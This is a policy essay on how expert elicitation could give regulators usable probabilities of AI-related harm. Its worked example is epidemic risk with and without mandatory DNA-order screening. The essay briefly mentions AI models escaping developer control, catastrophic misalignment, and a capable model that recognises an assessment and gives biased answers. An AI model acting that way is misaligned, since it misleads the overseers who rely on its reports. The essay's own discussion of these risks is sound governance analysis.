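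Lohn's method works well for the die because everyone knows it has six faces. Nobody knows how much there is to find out about AI catastrophe, so an expert can't easily say what share is still unknown. Lohn accepts that Belief and Plausibility are also attempts to quantify the unknowable, and that policymakers should be as skeptical of them as of probabilities. They may even be less accurate, since analysts have had less practice with them.

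Combining several experts makes the method more fragile. Suppose two experts say they are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. Lohn shows how much depends on what they mean by the rest. If it is all ignorance, both have some evidence for a catastrophe and none against it, so their combined Belief rises to 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32%. If the rest is certainty that no catastrophe will happen, one common method, Dempster's rule, multiplies the matching answers and discards the contradictory ones:

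(0.15 × 0.20) / (0.15 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.80) ≈ 4.2%

The gap widens quickly with more experts. If ten experts all say 15%, the combined Belief is about 80% on the first reading and about one in 34 million on the second. Both calculations treat each expert as an independent source of evidence, but AI researchers read many of the same papers. For experts who share evidence, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which works more like an average.

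The four conditions therefore matter at least as much for Lohn's method as for ordinary probabilities. Experts would need training in what "certainty" and "ignorance" mean, and analysts would have to ask about both instead of guessing them from a percentage. Reviewers would have to examine the combining rule, because it can change the answer more than the experts do. The choice of panel would also matter more, because under Dempster's rule every extra expert counts as new evidence.

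A range of probabilities is simpler. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an evaluator who puts the chance of a model producing inaccurate information at 25–50%. The evaluator can explain that this is at least as likely as tossing two heads in a row and at most as likely as getting heads on a single toss. Most people would understand this sooner than Belief and Plausibility, but a range doesn't separate ignorance from evidence against the event.

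Lohn's two extra questions, about how strong the evidence is for and against a catastrophe, are still worth asking. But a minister who hears "99.7% plausible" may mistake it for a prediction. Any danger that nobody has studied has a high Plausibility in this sense, even an invented one. A high Plausibility is therefore a poor reason to ban something, though it can be a good reason to investigate.

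### What each use demands of a number

How much a regulator should ask of an estimate depends on what it plans to do with it.

| Use | What the estimate must show | Conditions that matter most |
|---|---|---|
| Setting research priorities | The danger is a real possibility | Representativeness |
| Triggering monitoring | The risk has crossed a fixed threshold | Elicitation and transparency |
| Cost-benefit analysis | How much a rule would reduce the risk | All four, especially transparency and peer review |
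| Banning a product | This product is likely enough to cause serious harm | All four, plus evidence about the product |

Existing estimates are good enough for setting research priorities, because a badly chosen project wastes money but doesn't restrict anyone. *Radical Optionality* argues for building up governments' capacity to deal with AI, and it doesn't need a precise probability because it assumes only a "real possibility" that AI will bring changes as great as those of the industrial revolution within ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor also want more research on AI risks. Representativeness matters most when setting research priorities, because a panel without virologists or political scientists might overlook a danger worth studying.

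The critics' own example suggests how a number could be useful for monitoring. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment (AI systems causing a catastrophe by pursuing the wrong goals) a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Astronomers still took that risk seriously. The probability had passed 1%, the level at which the International Asteroid Warning Network issues a formal notice, and they kept observing the asteroid until they could rule out an impact.

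An AI regulator could set a similar threshold for requiring companies to report more incidents. The question put to the experts would need exact wording and the panel would have to stay much the same, or the estimate could cross the threshold without any change in the danger. Peer review could be lighter than for a ban, because a false alarm would only mean extra paperwork. Narayanan and Kapoor favour incident reporting, early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers however AI develops, so a government could also introduce these without waiting for a risk estimate.

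Cost-benefit analysis is more demanding because it requires an estimate of how much a rule would reduce the risk. The invented $200 million rule was worth adopting because it eliminated a 5% chance of a $10 billion disaster. If it cut the chance only from 5% to 4%, it would prevent an expected loss of $100 million, half its cost. The rule has to lower the probability by at least two percentage points to prevent an expected loss as large as its cost.

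Few of the published estimates compare the risk with and without a policy. Saeri and colleagues' Delphi study asked about both, but for a broad set of precautions rather than a particular rule. Another reader of *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* explained in the comments why this comparison is difficult. Scientists can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact if nobody tries to stop it. But AI companies already work to keep their systems under control because customers want products that follow instructions, so it is hard to say what "no precautions" would mean. Experts would need to know exactly what to assume, and reviewers would have to check that the rule caused the reduction credited to it.

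A ban needs the strongest justification. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan don't rule out precaution, but they argue that an intervention needs more justification if the government acts before any harm has occurred, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They consider voluntary testing before a model's release fairly mild, and licensing models far more extreme.

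The leaked draft of Anthropic's bill has more of the three features for some dangers than for others. Blocking a model that might help terrorists make a bioweapon has two of them, because the government would act in advance and the developer would bear the burden of what the terrorists might do. If the fear is that the model will escape the developer's control, the developer is more directly responsible, and only the first feature clearly applies. Neither case bypasses normal lawmaking, because a court would hear both under a law passed by Congress.

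Deciding whether to ban an AI model can require a less precise risk estimate than a cost-benefit analysis does. If the law set the threshold at a 10% chance of serious harm within a year, the regulator would only have to know that the risk was above 10%, not whether it was 20% or 40%. But the experts would have to estimate the risk from that particular model.

The Yucca Mountain study took about 18 months, which is far too long if a model might cause harm within weeks. A short suspension, such as the draft bill's initial 45 days, could reasonably rest on weaker evidence than a permanent ban. The regulator would have to start obtaining proper estimates during the suspension, because otherwise it would be asking the court for an extension on the same evidence.

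## What would an AI risk assessment need in order to meet the conditions?

AI researchers and forecasters have met each of the four conditions at least once, but no single estimate has met all four. A regulator could combine what SaferAI, Carlsmith and the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel each did well, but it would have to stop asking for "the probability of AI catastrophe", because no procedure can make up for a question that vague.

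### A narrower question

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a study of epidemic risk, comes closest to what a regulator needs. Researchers recruited 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters. The participants estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

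The median specialist put the risk at 0.3%, and at 1.5% assuming that AI models had gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, a summary of the study, reports that the estimates fell back close to 0.3% when the specialists considered countermeasures, including safeguards on the models and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

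An agency that could require screening but not model safeguards would need to know what screening achieves alone. It could put this question to a panel:

> Assume that throughout 2029 anyone can pay to use an AI model that matches a top team of virologists on a named troubleshooting test, and that its developer keeps the safeguards described in the briefing book. What is the probability that people cause an epidemic, deliberately or by accident, that begins in 2029 and kills more than 100,000 people worldwide within two years? Answer (a) if companies selling DNA may choose whether to screen orders, and (b) if a rule has required them all to do so since January 1, 2029.

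| | "The probability of AI catastrophe" | The panel's question |
|---|---|---|
| System | Any AI | A publicly available model with a stated test score |
| Harm | Undefined | More than 100,000 deaths in one epidemic |
| Period | Often none | Epidemics that begin in 2029 |
| Safeguards | Unstated | Those in the briefing book, with and without the rule |

The wording of each question will need several drafts. EPA's task force illustrates its clairvoyant test with a homeowner who asks how much lead is in their soil. Before answering, the clairvoyant has to ask how deep to measure, where the property ends and whether to include the ground under the paving.

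The experts would answer the panel's question once more for a world in which no available model reaches the test score. The difference between this answer and (a) would show how much the AI model adds to the risk, much as Murray and colleagues compare cyberattacks with and without AI. The question leaves out whether AI caused the epidemic, because investigators might never find out whether the culprit had used a chatbot.

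### What the rule would change

The agency needs the difference between (a) and (b) because a high risk doesn't mean that a particular rule would reduce it much. Here are three invented experts:

| Expert | (a) Without the rule | (b) With the rule | Reduction in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0% | 4.9% | 0.1 |
| B | 1.0% | 0.4% | 0.6 |
| C | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.4 |

Expert A's probability is ten times C's, but A expects the rule to achieve only a quarter as much as C does, perhaps because A thinks attackers would buy DNA abroad. An agency that cited A's 5% in support of the rule would be relying on the expert who expects it to achieve the least.

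If each such epidemic killed exactly 100,000 people, the rule would prevent an expected 100 deaths in 2029 according to A, 600 according to B and 400 according to C. At $10 million per death prevented, those benefits would be worth $1 billion, $6 billion and $4 billion. If the rule cost $2 billion a year, its benefits would exceed its cost according to B and C but not A. Some epidemics would kill far more than 100,000 people, so the panel should also estimate the likely number of deaths.

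The analysts should calculate each expert's reduction in risk before combining the experts' estimates. In the table, the median of the three reductions is 0.4 percentage points, but the median risk falls by 0.6 points, from 1.0% to 0.4%.

Experts in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues estimated that precautions would cut the number of risks with more than a 10% chance of catastrophe from 18 to five, but they were judging general precautions rather than a particular rule.

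### Running the panel

| Step | In the example | Condition it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Independent sponsor | A public agency pays, and a contractor with no AI companies as clients runs the study | Representativeness |
| Bounded question | The contractor tests the wording on a virologist who won't be on the panel | Elicitation |
| Public nomination | Anyone can nominate experts, using published criteria | Representativeness |
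| Balanced briefing book | Supporters and critics of the rule both supply evidence | Elicitation |
| Training and seed questions | Experts practise with small probabilities and answer seed questions | Elicitation |
| Individual estimates | Each expert answers in a private interview and gives reasons | Elicitation and transparency |
| Discussion and revision | The experts debate the answers, then revise their own in private | Elicitation |
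| Results for each expert | The report gives everyone's answers and reasons under code letters | Transparency |
| Outside review | Specialists review the script before the interviews and the report afterwards | Peer review |
| Scheduled repeats | A partly new panel answers every year, which tests whether others get similar results | Transparency |

Hetes, who co-chaired EPA's task force, warns in *Challenges for Policy Makers and Practitioners* that some people see expert elicitation as an easily manipulated "black box". Hetes thinks a sponsor invites that suspicion by controlling the question, the choice of experts or the use of the results. AI companies therefore shouldn't commission the study, though a law could make them pay into a public fund for it.

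An agency that has already drafted a rule has a stake in the experts' answer, because a large estimated reduction in risk would justify the rule. It should publish the question and the interview script before it commits to the rule, and let the contractor choose the experts.

The agency still has to decide how much risk is acceptable, which isn't a question for scientists alone. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, argue that no major framework for regulating AI sets a numerical limit on acceptable risk. In aviation, a critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours. Levy and Perl want a public authority to set a limit for each AI system and engineers to test whether the system stays within it. These tests couldn't answer the DNA question, because they measure random errors in systems such as automatic brakes and leave out deliberate attacks.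 But the same division of work would suit a panel, with experts estimating the risk and officials deciding whether it is acceptable.

When choosing experts, the contractor should set some nominees aside as reviewers. EPA's task force wants both reviewers who know the subject and reviewers who know elicitation, and nobody who sat on the panel can review its work. In a small field, the panel could otherwise include everyone who is qualified. The contractor should also record who declines to join the panel and compare their published views with those of the people who accept.

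The briefing book would include studies of how much AI helps people in the laboratory and evidence that attacks are rare. Murray and colleagues note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years limits how high the risk can plausibly be. To avoid swaying the experts, the book should leave out earlier estimates, including the 0.3% and 1.5%, until the experts have given their first answers.

Training matters especially because the probabilities are likely to be small. In the tournament's experiment, a different answer format and a few examples changed people's estimates by a factor of nearly a million. Each expert should answer both as a percentage and as "1 in X", and the interviewer should point out any mismatch. The interviewer should also let experts break the problem down in their own way, as the Yucca Mountain volcanologists did, because EPA's task force warns that an unfamiliar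 structure can bias the answers.

Unpublished experiments make good seed questions because the analysts can know the result before the experts do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a randomized trial in which the group Active Site tested how access to AI models affected people's laboratory skills. Superforecasters predicted the results more accurately than specialists in biosecurity or virology. That is a reason to include a superforecaster on the panel, though one trial can't show who is better at judging the risk of an epidemic.

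After the forecasters learned the trial's results and saw one another's forecasts, their estimates of epidemic risk moved much closer together. Because they received both, it isn't clear how much of the change came from the results and how much from the other forecasts. A panel could separate the two effects by asking its experts for new estimates after presenting the evidence, and again after showing them one another's estimates.

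The experts should use the discussion to find out why their answers differ. An expert who misread the question or missed a study can correct the mistake. But a virologist and an epidemiologist may trust different kinds of evidence, and EPA's task force advises against averaging answers that differ for that kind of reason.

Reviewers should see the script before the interviews because some mistakes, like the one in the standing panel's question about votes, cannot be fixed afterwards.

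### Legal limits, cost and time

The DNA question involves at least five subjects: AI testing, virology, DNA manufacture, terrorism and public health. Two people with opposing views on each would make a panel of ten. In the United States, the Paperwork Reduction Act requires a federal agency to get OMB's approval before surveying more than nine people, so this panel would need it. Approval usually involves two rounds of public comment, lasting 60 and 30 days.

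The requirement still applies if an agency hires a contractor, because the law also covers studies that an agency sponsors. But an approval can last up to three years, so an agency could get approval once for a standing panel and then repeat the same questions.

The Federal Advisory Committee Act applies to groups that an agency sets up or manages to get their collective advice. It requires a formal charter, a balanced membership, and meetings and records that are generally open to the public. Group discussions are more likely to fall under the Act than private interviews, so having experts debate their answers creates a legal risk. According to EPA's task force, the Act doesn't apply if a contractor establishes, controls and manages the panel. The agency then can't quietly direct the contractor's choices, which also protects the study's independence. It should still publish its records,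 because a legal exemption wouldn't make the study more transparent.

EPA's elicitations have cost between $200,000 and $2 million. Prices have risen by nearly half since the task force published those figures in 2011, so the upper end would now be about $3 million. That is little compared with a rule costing $2 billion a year, but it pays for a study of only one well-defined question. A regulator worried about ten dangers might need ten studies.

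Time is a bigger problem. Defining and structuring the question, hiring a contractor and choosing the experts all come before the first interview. The task force's estimates for these steps add up to 11 to 20 months, though some of the work can overlap.

AI regulators may have only weeks to assess a model. An order that President Trump signed in June 2026 provides for government review of powerful AI models before their release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that the review lasts 30 days, cut from 90 in an earlier draft. An agency can't recruit and train a panel in that time. It might get an answer from a panel that already had its contract, training and basic script in place, although an expert working part-time can take up to a month on one of SaferAI's risk models.

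### Evidence that companies keep secret

A panel would also need evidence that only an AI model's developer has. Participants at the risk-modelling workshop that Jackson and colleagues organized suggested tiered disclosure, in which the public sees the general structure of a risk model and trusted specialists see the details. They also proposed legal protection for companies that report a danger in good faith before they have fixed it. Finally, they suggested an independent body like NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which was set up because airlines were reluctant to share data directly with regulators.

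Confidential evidence makes the transparency condition harder to meet, because the public should be able to see what the experts relied on. The panel could partly address this by answering twice, before and after seeing the confidential material, and publishing both sets of answers. If an expert's estimate rose from 1% to 4%, readers would know that the expert found the confidential evidence alarming, without learning what it was. Reviewers with the same access could check whether the evidence justified the change.

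In the DNA study, a detailed explanation of why attacks fail might help someone plan a better one, so the agency might have to withhold part of the experts' reasoning as well. It would then satisfy at most three of the four transparency items, and should say so.

### AI models that arrive before the report does

A briefing book can be out of date before the panel finishes. In April 2026, AI reached a software milestone eight months earlier than most forecasters had expected, and EPA's task force allows more than eight months for preparing a study.

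The example question partly solves this by describing the model's abilities instead of naming a current product. If a new model reaches the test score a year earlier than expected, the experts' answers still apply, as long as the other assumptions hold. The panel could also give estimates for several test scores in advance. A regulator would then test each new model and look up the estimate for its score.

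Test results still need interpretation. The forecasters who studied Active Site's trial predicted that an outbreak would be about twice as likely if a later trial found that AI made people five times as successful in the laboratory. Attackers would also have to obtain materials, avoid detection and release the virus, and better laboratory skills might not help with those steps.

Many participants at the risk-modelling workshop thought important new evidence, such as a much more capable model or a new kind of attack, should prompt an update even if none is scheduled. This works only if someone keeps a list of the assumptions behind each estimate and checks them regularly. Asking the panel again every year is also useful, because the people keeping the list may miss a gradual change. Replacing about a third of the panel each time would bring in new views, while the remaining experts' answers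 would show whether they had changed their minds.

AI models could also serve as the experts, which would be much faster and cheaper. The workshop's participants were interested in this because few people understand both AI and a subject such as virology. Jackson and colleagues cite research in which AI models produced plausible and consistent estimates of cyber risk. But other research found that different models gave inconsistent answers and favoured well-documented situations. Nobody has shown that AI models' estimates of AI risk are accurate.

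Jackson and colleagues also point out that the method is circular, since AI systems would be helping to judge the danger of AI systems. A capable model might recognize the purpose of the questions and give biased answers. Simulated experts are probably also very similar to one another. If the errors of ten characters played by one model had a correlation of 0.9 (an invented figure), they would be worth only

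10 / (1 + 9 × 0.9) ≈ 1.1

independent experts. It would be safer to use AI models to look for ambiguities in the script, contradictions in the answers and routes to disaster that the panel has missed. People should still provide the probabilities.

### Dangers that a panel can't estimate

The DNA question works because specialists know something about each stage of an attack. Experts have much less knowledge to draw on when estimating whether an AI system will escape human control. In 2003 the American Bar Association warned that elicitation can create a "false sense of precision" when the underlying science is too uncertain. EPA's task force suggests that when knowledge is this limited, experts could help rank scenarios instead of assigning numbers to them.

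Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) report in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that the UK's National Security Risk Assessment also leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or less likely than one in 100,000 a year. The tournament's superforecasters gave extinction from AI by 2030 a 0.0001% chance, or roughly one in eight million a year, far below that limit. The AI experts gave it a 0.02% chance, or about one in 40,000 a year, which is above the limit. The choice of panel could therefore decide whether the assessment includes the risk.

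Mengesha and colleagues propose planning without probabilities. They describe a wide range of AI crises and ask which government powers would help in each, and whether officials could use them in time. They give priority to the powers that help in the most crises. In a pilot covering 13 of 65 powers, mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries came near the top under most of the ranking rules they tried. The evidence is thin, since at most two people rated each power. An agency also couldn't use the method to decide whether a $2 billion rule is worth its cost, but it would let a government prepare for dangers whose probability no panel can estimate.

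### Who could run it

| Body | Could it run an elicitation? | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission's AI Office, with its scientific panel | Yes | A required method for obtaining probabilities |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Possibly, for broad questions | A mandate for new research and access to company evidence |
| Auditors under the White House accord | No, but they could supply evidence | Legal force, and independence in how companies choose them |
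| Risk-modelling workshop | No, but its participants could help to write the script | Permanent staff and legal authority |

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers that have signed it to estimate the probability and severity of serious risks from their most advanced models. But developers can give these estimates in words, such as "moderate", and they have a financial interest in the models they are assessing. The AI Office could publish a standard script and ask its scientific panel to repeat the most important estimates independently. The panel's 60 members already declare their interests and can ask for confidential information, so the EU would need to add less than any other jurisdiction.

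The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and come from many countries, which would help with representativeness. But the panel's main task is to summarize existing research in a yearly report, and it can't make companies share test results. It could compare elicitations by different governments, or run its own on a broad question that needs no secret evidence.

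Participants at the risk-modelling workshop discussed a similar role for a body like the UN's climate panel. Jackson and colleagues caution that the climate panel's need for consensus has exposed it to pressure from governments that prefer cautious estimates. An AI panel that published each expert's answer would have less reason to seek consensus, and governments would find it harder to weaken the result.

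The White House accord is a set of promises by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the government is considering whether to make it binding.

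Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that each company has since agreed to form a safety team and hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026. Minimum internal standards for technical safety controls are due by January 31, 2027, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Standards for safety controls are also not standards for estimating risk, so a company could follow all its own procedures without knowing how likely its model is to help someone cause an epidemic.

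Two people in the auditing business want rules for auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit them, and Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that a credible market would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both writers' firms could gain from such rules, but their worry is reasonable, because a company that chooses its own auditor can look for a lenient one. Jackson and colleagues suggest studying random assignment of evaluators as a remedy. If the accord adopted random assignment and required auditors to publish their main findings, a panel could use those findings in its briefing book.
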